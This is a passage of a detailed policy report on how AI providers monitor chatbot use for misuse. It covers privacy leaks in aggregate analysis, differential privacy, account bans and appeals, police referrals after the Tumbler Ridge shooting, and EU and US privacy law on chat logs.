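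Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The outsider wouldn't know which weeks a study will cover, and the added conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it was about to publish, and reports that they couldn't. The researchers did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

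Annamalai and colleagues reply that sharing the tool with outside researchers gives more people a motive to attack and inside knowledge of a study's timing. They are right that the Imperial audit doesn't address their attack, because the auditors worked from finished data and couldn't add conversations. But their own results suggest that in samples of Anthropic's size, the danger to a typical user is small. It is greater for someone a determined attacker has targeted.

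Simpler systems can leak without any attack. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings revealed at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting text that resembled contact details stopped all of these leaks, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The text filter was probably responsible for most of the improvement, because if the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the remaining 32 had leaked without it. The filter was also designed to recognise the planted strings, so the test provides little evidence about descriptions that identify a person without a name or number.

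### Mathematical guarantees

*Differential privacy* replaces the instruction to a model with a limit on how much one record can affect the output. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E,

P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in E) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 1, adding one record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees very little. Programs usually meet the limit by adding random noise to counts.

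*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise to the clustering, to the cluster sizes and to counts of keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the keywords, so it has no private details to leak. The guarantee reduces coverage. At the weakest privacy setting, with ε = 10 for the clustering step, the system covered 72% of the topics found by a version of Clio without the guarantee. At ε = 2 it covered only 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

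Urania also protects individual conversations rather than people. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, the effective ε can be 20 times as large. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) solves this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. However, the method counts only concepts that the analyst has chosen in advance from other data, so it cannot discover a new kind of misuse, as Clio can.

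Google has gone further in practice, with a system that processes the data inside secure hardware (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). According to slides published by USENIX, a computing association, neither the analyst nor the operator can see the data, and the system discovers categories with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 per user.

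The same guarantee limits misuse detection. Suppose a report protects each user with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, and would raise a false alarm about a planned attack in 1% of months. An attacker using one account can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 2.7%, however alarming their conversations are. With three accounts the limit is about 20%, and with five the guarantee no longer restricts detection. A report with a strong guarantee can therefore still find spam networks with many accounts, but it can't reliably find a lone attacker using one.

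### When a cluster leads back to an account

Whether Anthropic can trace a cluster to its users depends on why it ran the analysis. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research or product analysis. In safety runs, authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it and read conversations to check for violations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, says the company doesn't use the clusters for automated enforcement. Such enforcement could wrongly penalise security students whose conversations fall in a cluster about break-ins.

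The boundary is less clear when a research run reveals misuse. The Safeguards team receives only aggregated data from the run, but Anthropic describes no rule against the team starting a safety run on the same subject. That would be a reasonable response to a dangerous finding, but a user whose conversation was first included in an anonymous study could later come under individual review.

Safety runs also cover some business customers. In 2024 they included part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API but excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention. That exclusion predates the 30-day storage rule for Covered Models, so those organisations can't assume it applies to the conversations Anthropic now keeps.

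## From a flag to human review, a ban or a police report

Software can flag a conversation almost at once, but a person may need ten minutes to read it and judge what it means. In the invented example of a million conversations, the first-stage monitor raised 50,088 flags, which would take about 8,350 hours to review at that pace. The second stage reduced these to about 584, which would take about 97 hours. If the million conversations were one day's traffic, the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts to read all the first-stage flags, but only about 12 to read those left after the second stage. A large provider therefore has to let software dismiss most flags unread, even though this clears some offenders.

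### What reviewers look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence. Trained staff read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and consider how the user has behaved over time. They decide whether the user broke the rules and whether the user may carry out an attack, then dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. Only a limited number of cases reach an in-depth investigation, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria that OpenAI doesn't list.

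OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems can detect a warning sign without capturing what the user meant. But reviewers also lack context. They can read a user's earlier chats if OpenAI still has them, but they usually can't tell whether someone owns a gun or is writing a crime novel unless the user mentions it.

Anthropic has published less about its reviewers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that detect violations and "account-level actions" against offenders, but not who decides whether to act on a detection. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. For API customers, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole API account. A business can therefore receive a warning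 because of prompts that a few of its users typed, even if its staff never saw them.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for violence. It says it has "zero tolerance" for using its tools to assist violence and aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The last column is calculated from its rounded figures and is approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

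| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of successful appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them, but the figures can't show which because they don't divide the bans by reason. The periods may also not be fully comparable, since Anthropic (2025) mentioned only usage policy violations when it introduced its first figures, while Anthropic (2026) also listed the terms of service and regional restrictions.

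The 42,000 reversals are the best-documented evidence of wrongful bans at either company, but they don't give the total. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If Anthropic had been wrong about the rest as often as it was about the appealed ones, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and spammers can open another account.

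Anthropic's staff almost certainly didn't read every case before banning the account. At ten minutes each, 11.4 million cases would take 1.9 million hours, or half a year's work for more than 1,800 full-time reviewers. Software probably made most of the decisions, or staff applied one decision to many accounts at once. In its privacy policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic says it doesn't make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated processing alone. Either people are involved in a way that takes less than ten minutes per case, or Anthropic doesn't consider most bans to have such effects.

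To appeal, users must log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic can also pause a whole organisation because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. These members can ask for a review, but may be unable to work in the meantime. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers, refers to recent reports of a company losing access in this way.

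The main figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* overview cover government requests and child-safety reports, and include no comparable totals. OpenAI's threat reports instead describe particular bans. In February 2026, for example, it disclosed bans on romance scammers and on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Such cases show offenders' methods, but readers can't use them to estimate how often OpenAI bans the wrong person.

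### When a provider contacts the police

Police can ask a provider for a user's data, and a provider can also contact the police without being asked. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for content and 28 emergency requests. Over the same period, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse reports, and Anthropic sent 15,079. US law requires providers to report child abuse material they find, but companies have generally set their own policies on whether to report planned violence.

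OpenAI's policy on violence has become firmer. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that users need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This matters because few people planning violence are likely to set out all three in a chat.

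Anthropic's published standard is broader and less specific. Since 8 July 2026, its privacy policy has allowed the company to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to address illegal activity. The policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent, and it doesn't commit the company to disclosing anything. The change covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

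Before July, Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose data when it judged this necessary to protect anyone's health and safety, so it could already warn the police on its own judgement. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treats the new clause as a cause for alarm. The new edition does add explicit references to serious harm to property and to illegal activity in general.

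OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to an OpenAI post covered in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals, and Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that there was no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to start reporting regularly in early 2027. Anthropic's transparency figures don't include a count of violence-related referrals.

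### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The attacker died by suicide, and at least 25 people were wounded. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a police referral. They found a violation and banned the account, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

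According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI approached the Canadian police only after it learned of the attack.

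After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account and gave it to investigators. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed the account. Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones later reviewed large parts of both accounts and reported extensive discussion of weapons and mass killing, including messages on the day of the attack about school shootings. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

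Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed that the company offered no substantial new measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact for the Canadian police, improve its detection of returning offenders and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence. O'Leary also wrote that, under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer to the police the account it had banned in June 2025.

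OpenAI had begun revising those criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI had relaxed its threshold before 10 February, it could have applied the new rule to cases it had already closed. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He said the company would do so, but OpenAI didn't confirm this when the Canadian news site BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

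### The lawsuits

Families had sued OpenAI in California by July, when AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia was preparing its own case. Around the start of September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

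On 21 September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. They want compensation for recovery costs, including a new school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Their central allegation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), is that safety staff recommended contacting the police and the company's leaders failed to act. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the first account instead of blocking it permanently, and that Altman later apologised for not contacting the police. OpenAI has maintained that the case didn't meet its threshold at the time.

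In December, a California complaint gave another account of the internal debate. It alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to tell the Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) also reports on new filings that quote the chats.

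No court has ruled on these claims. British Columbia is making eight claims against OpenAI under California law, and its case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The plaintiffs could therefore prove everything they allege about the internal review and still lose if the court finds that OpenAI had no legal duty to call the police.

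### A dispute about escalation

The automated flag on the first account reached human reviewers, who banned the user and considered a police report. ChatGPT also stores ordinary chats until the user deletes them, so OpenAI still had unflagged text to read. The dispute is about what OpenAI did with what it had found, and storing more conversations wouldn't have settled that.

It is harder to say whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable. People who know about the attack will find the earlier messages more alarming than the reviewers did. A fair assessment would compare the messages with those in other cases OpenAI reviewed that month. If hundreds of users had written similar things and never attacked anyone, the messages were weak evidence of an attack. If the account stood out, as the reported reaction of some employees suggests, the case for calling the police was much stronger. OpenAI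 hasn't published that comparison.

OpenAI says it would now refer the account, which suggests that its old threshold was too strict, although it said this after the attack. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that the gap between OpenAI's promises and its plans for carrying them out shows the need for enforceable obligations. The argument is strongest for matters that outsiders can't see, such as who may overrule a reviewer who wants to call the police. A company could change that procedure without telling anyone, even if it kept its published criteria.

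### Would linking the two accounts have helped?

Better linking of accounts would at least have given OpenAI another chance to consider the case. Reviewers could have seen that someone banned over violence had returned and was writing about it again, and the combined history might have crossed a threshold that the first account alone did not. OpenAI found the second account once the attacker's name was public, which suggests that it held information that could identify the user but hadn't connected it to the earlier ban in time.

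How much this would have helped depends on whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account. If they didn't, a link to the banned account could have brought it to a reviewer's attention. If they did and a reviewer saw it, OpenAI already had a second chance to act, and the problem was again the decision about what to do next.

A link also helps only if it leads to more than another ban. OpenAI normally responds to a returning offender by closing the new account. That might have cut the attacker off from ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and the attacker could have moved to another company's model. A better rule would be that whenever someone returns after a ban for violence, a reviewer decides afresh whether to refer them to the police.

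To connect June with February, OpenAI needed to keep the identifying details of banned users, and preferably the flagged chats that explained the ban, for at least eight months. It didn't need to keep everyone's conversations, and a 30-day log of all traffic would have been too short. But keeping these records for months also preserves mistakes, and someone wrongly banned last year could come under suspicion again for opening a new account.

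### The harm from reporting too much

Since Tumbler Ridge, providers have been under pressure to call the police sooner. Lowering the threshold for referral would probably help in some cases, but it would also expose more harmless people to police attention. Suppose reviewers investigate 10,000 accounts in a year, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone. The table compares two invented referral rules.

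| Rule | Future attackers referred | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 1% of harmless users | 4 of 10 | about 100 |
| Loose: refers 10% of harmless users | 8 of 10 | about 1,000 |

Under the loose rule, the police hear about four more attackers and about 900 more harmless people, or about 225 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept 225 unnecessary phone calls for a good chance of preventing a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 225 armed visits. The provider has little control over whether the police call or visit, and even a correct referral doesn't ensure that they can stop the attack.

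OpenAI hasn't reported how many of its 200 referrals concerned a real threat, or how many sent the police to a novelist or someone in distress. Mistakes about fiction are better documented at an earlier stage, when classifiers flag content. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, flagged Dungeons & Dragons statistics. A human reviewer would presumably dismiss that flag at once, but a realistic first-person story about a shooting is much harder to judge.

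In August 2025 OpenAI wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Users who expect a police visit may also stop telling anyone about suicidal thoughts. But a case can involve both self-harm and harm to others. According to Follman, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had uploaded images of both. A reviewer who treats such a user only as someone in need of support may miss a danger to others, but calling the police may frighten a person who was never going to hurt anyone.

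The lawsuits may make companies more willing to report. If courts recognise a duty to warn, a provider that stays silent about a future attacker could face dozens of claims. Someone the police visit needlessly will rarely know which flag caused it, and would probably find it much harder to sue. Companies would have a financial reason to refer doubtful cases even when their reviewers think the person is harmless.

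Providers can also take steps between a ban and a police report. OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, sharing only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Its October 2026 plans included answering more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs and ending conversations that fixate on violence. A provider can reasonably take these milder steps on weaker evidence, but they do not replace a call to the police when an attack seems imminent. A parent or friend may also be in danger, as the deaths at the attacker's home in Tumbler Ridge show.

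## What privacy law permits and requires

EU law requires a provider that monitors for misuse to justify every use of personal data, even a scan that takes a fraction of a second. US federal law mostly lets providers read and store what their customers type, but restricts whom they may share it with.

### The EU's three-step test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any provider that offers its service to people in the EU. Scanning a prompt counts as processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis under Article 6 even if the provider discards the prompt afterwards. Consent is a poor basis because offenders would refuse it. A legal duty counts only if EU or member state law imposes it, so a provider can't rely on a duty under American law. Providers therefore usually have to rely on "legitimate interests".

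The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, restated the test for this basis in an opinion on AI models. A provider must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that people's rights and interests don't outweigh it (EDPB, 2024). SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* reports that the opinion's examples include a chatbot that assists users and the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, but only where the processing is strictly necessary.

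The first step is easy to satisfy for serious misuse, since the GDPR's recitals list fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. A provider also has some interest in enforcing its rule against ghost-written essays, but that interest would justify much less intrusion.

The other two steps depend on how much the provider stores and for how long. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (*data minimisation*) and requires the provider to delete or anonymise the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose (*storage limitation*). The provider must also be able to demonstrate that it complies.

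### The test for storing everything for 30 days

The invented service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse, and its two-stage monitor flags about 584. The table compares what the provider would hold at any time if it kept all conversations for 30 days with what it would hold if it kept only the flagged ones for that long.

| | Store everything | Store only flagged conversations |
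|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3,000 | about 2,500 |
| Legitimate use | 29,997,000 | about 15,000 |

Storing everything preserves about 500 more cases of misuse, but also roughly 60,000 more legitimate conversations for each of those cases. It also preserves the harmless-looking messages around a flagged one, which may clear an innocent user or reveal that someone split a harmful task across several messages.

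Necessity is harder to show. A provider has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work about as well, and in the experiments on linked sessions, a few selected messages or a structured record often did. It would also have to justify the length of the window, for example by showing that 30 days of history reveals many more cases than seven. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such figures, and under the GDPR their absence counts against the provider.

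In the final balancing, the main objection to the logs is that nearly everyone in them has done nothing wrong, and many have told the model things they would tell few people. The severity of the possible harm weighs in favor of logging, as do safeguards such as fixed deletion dates and no staff access by default. Anthropic's rule also covers only its most capable models. A provider could probably justify keeping full logs for 30 days for models that can help with a serious cyberattack, if it documented how much the logs add. It would be much harder to justify keeping the same logs for every model to enforce every rule in a usage policy.

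### The test for storing only flagged content

Flag-only storage passes the necessity step more easily, because the provider has a reason to keep each conversation. The strength of that reason depends on the precision of the flags. In the example, about six in seven stored conversations are legitimate. If the provider kept everything the first stage flagged, it would hold 1.5 million conversations, of which only about one in 500 would be misuse, so its storage would be closer to filtered continuous logging than to a record of suspects.

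Storing only flagged conversations affects far fewer people than logging every conversation for 30 days, but it can harm each of them more. A flagged conversation may count towards a ban, while an unflagged one in a 30-day log will probably be deleted unread. Monitoring also wrongly flags some groups, such as security testers, disproportionately often.

The retention period can also change the result. If the provider in the example kept flagged conversations for two years, the limit Anthropic sets for flagged chats, it would accumulate about 365,000 legitimate conversations. Two years is easier to defend for confirmed misuse, since investigators may need to recognise a returning offender. It is hard to defend for unreviewed flags, and harder still for flags a reviewer has dismissed. A provider could keep new flags for a few weeks and retain them longer only if misuse is confirmed.

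Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. It could usually do so when it has a credible suspicion of misuse, but less easily when it has never suspected the person of anything.

### Sensitive data and automated bans

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A month of chat logs will almost certainly contain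 sensitive data.

The legal case for continuous logging may be weakest against the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data, such as health data. But a chatbot also processes health data when it answers a question about chemotherapy, so a strict reading would call into question the legality of the chatbot itself. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU Court of Justice applied the prohibition to search engines only within the limits of what they can do. Courts might treat chatbots the same way, but a provider that stores the text for longer has a weaker claim to such leniency. Article 10 also restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, and whether that covers an automated flag of suspected crime is unsettled.

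Almost any large monitoring system will need a *data protection impact assessment*. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk, and lists large-scale processing of sensitive data as an example. The provider must describe the system, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out its safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite those safeguards, the provider must consult the regulator before processing begins. The GDPR doesn't require providers to publish these assessments, although they would clarify much that retention terms don't.

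Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, for example when a contract requires them, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Losing access to a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't significant enough, but losing an account that a freelancer depends on for income may be. Having a person approve every recommendation may not be enough to avoid the rule. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily. Courts could treat a misuse score the same way if reviewers nearly always follow it.

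The main difficulties vary with the design:

| Design | Main difficulty under the GDPR | What would strengthen the provider's case |
|---|---|---|
| Store all and read on a flag | Necessity, and sensitive data from people under no suspicion | Measured gains from each extra week of logs |
| Store only on a flag | Long storage of false flags | High precision and early deletion of dismissed flags |
| Scan and discard | Bans based on scores that nobody can check against the text | Deleting old scores and offering a real appeal |
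| Aggregate analysis | Summaries that identify someone, or that staff can trace to accounts | Minimum group sizes and tests for leaks |
| Leave the logs with the customer | Unclear division of responsibility | A contract that assigns each duty |

### Who is responsible for a business customer's data

Suppose an insurer in Lyon uses Claude to draft replies to claimants. The insurer decides why and how to use the claimants' data, which makes it the *controller*. Anthropic, which processes that data on the insurer's instructions, is a *processor*. If Anthropic then keeps the prompts for 30 days to look for misuse, it pursues its own purpose. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing.

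As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis and must respond to claimants who ask for their data. It must also make sure claimants know about the processing, even though they may never have heard of the provider. The insurer needs a legal basis for passing their data to another controller and should mention this in its privacy notice. A contract may describe safety monitoring as the customer's instruction, but regulators look at who actually makes the decisions, and a customer that can't refuse or shorten the monitoring is not really instructing the provider.

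Moving the logs to the customer's own storage doesn't necessarily end the provider's responsibility. The Court of Justice held in its *Jehovah's Witnesses* judgment (2018) that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. A provider that decides what its software looks for in the customer's logs, and acts on the results, probably remains responsible for that analysis.

### Confidential messages and general monitoring

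The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits outsiders from intercepting or storing communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. Since the end of 2020, the prohibition has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary chat with a model, because the definition of a messaging service concerns exchanges between people, and the model's provider runs the other side of the conversation. That could change if several people talk to each other in a chat that includes a model.

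Article 5(3) of the directive matters more for cross-request monitoring. It requires consent to read information from a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. A provider that collects device fingerprints to recognise banned users may therefore need to rely on that exception, which may not apply because a returning user did not request the check.

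The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans *general monitoring obligations*, so no EU country may require an online intermediary to monitor everything its users store or send. An intermediary may still choose to do so if it complies with the GDPR. It is unsettled how far chatbots count as intermediaries. A provider that keeps a user's chat history stores information at the user's request, as a hosting company does, but the provider's own model writes the replies. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the DSA, which suggests that it considers at least part of its service covered.

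If a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires its provider to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty also covers crimes that are only likely to happen, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. OpenAI's published threshold, an "imminent and credible" risk, could therefore be too high for European cases. The article doesn't require providers to search for threats, so a provider that stores and reads less will have fewer threats to report.

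### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce those risks, and to track and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, if an AI system's failure directly or indirectly led to them.

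The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, turns these duties into procedures. Its safety chapter commits providers to monitoring their models after release. The possible methods it lists include user feedback, privacy-preserving logging, and information about breaches of the provider's rules. It sets no storage period and doesn't require any of the five designs. A provider could meet this commitment by combining aggregate analysis and incident reports.

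The code is stricter about incidents. A provider must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 10 days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm. It must keep the related documentation for at least five years. A provider that has deleted the conversations may never learn that its model was involved, so the deadlines may never start.

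Providers can't use the AI Act to bypass the GDPR, because the Act leaves data protection law unchanged. The Act's duty to reduce risk strengthens the claim that monitoring serves a legitimate interest, but it is too general to justify a particular log on its own.

### US rules on stored communications

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986, the main federal law on stored messages, makes it a crime to break into a communications service and read stored messages. It exempts the service's own provider, so it doesn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from scanning its own logs. A company that promises zero data retention (ZDR) but secretly keeps the data could still face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving customers.

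Under the Stored Communications Act, a company that carries or stores communications for the public generally can't reveal their contents, with exceptions that include the user's consent and emergencies. The emergency exception lets the company tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's threshold for police referrals fits this exception well. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which the exception doesn't cover, so Anthropic would need another ground, such as consent through its terms.

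It is uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The closest category is a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for its customers. The Act protects the contents from disclosure only if the provider is not authorised to access them for purposes other than storage or processing. Terms that let a provider read chats for model training, and perhaps for its own safety research, could therefore weaken the user's legal protection. A business customer with zero data retention is in a better position under this test than a consumer.

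### Why providers keep flagged child abuse images

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. For the largest services, the fine for a first knowing failure can reach $850,000. The statute, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, states that it doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for such material, so companies that scan uploads do it voluntarily.

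Congress has a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a law forced providers to search everyone's files, courts might treat the providers as agents of the government, and defendants could try to exclude the evidence those searches found.

These rules help explain why OpenAI keeps an image for manual review when its scanner detects possible abuse material, even for a customer with ZDR. OpenAI gives no legal reason for the exception, but a scanner can be wrong, and a reviewer can establish whether the company has something to report. Once OpenAI files a report, the statute requires it to preserve the reported contents for a year, regardless of its contract with the customer.

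Human review may also affect whether police need a warrant to open a reported file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported automatically and no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more willing to rely on automated matches to known images. Human review is more important for a new image because there is no known copy to match.

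### Health data

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital must have a *business associate agreement* (BAA) with a technology company before sending it patient data to handle on the hospital's behalf. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data and requires the company to protect it. HIPAA itself doesn't require zero data retention (ZDR), so an AI provider can keep medical prompts for a time if the agreement allows it.

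Customers who have signed OpenAI's health-data agreement can process patient data under Safety Retention or Private Retention, even though OpenAI may then store some of it. But the agreement doesn't cover live web search, and a version limited to stored pages is covered only with ZDR. Anthropic likewise allows only certain configurations of its health-data service to use Covered Models.

HIPAA generally doesn't protect people who describe their symptoms to a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's provider isn't working for their doctor or insurer. Federal health-privacy law may therefore protect a patient's description of a miscarriage when a clinic's assistant sends it to a model, but not when the patient types the same description into a consumer chatbot at home.

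### When courts and police demand the logs

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted to search the logs for copies of their articles. The order covered consumer chats that users had deleted, as well as ordinary API traffic. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

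OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and OpenAI resumed normal deletion on 26 September 2025, although it had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

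None of the people in the sample were parties to the case, and few could have expected a newspaper's lawyers to search their chats. The case shows that any log kept for safety can later be used for a purpose that neither the provider nor the user chose. A company that stores only flagged content exposes fewer people to this risk, but those it exposes may already look suspicious. When customers hold their own logs, lawyers can demand the logs from them.

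Police can obtain the contents of chats with a search warrant. While they seek the warrant, they can ask a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days and renew the request for another 90, which can keep a conversation well beyond a 30-day retention limit. Storing data in Europe doesn't necessarily prevent access, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it. Article 48 of the GDPR restricts transfers based only on a foreign court's order, so a provider can face conflicting duties.

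In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Investigators of a child abuse site had learned from a suspect about some harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and they used those prompts to request his details. Misuse monitoring would not have flagged the prompts, and such a request works only if the provider still has searchable text.

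A provider's right to monitor can also count against users in court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that legal privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to the authorities.

### Canada's answer to Tumbler Ridge

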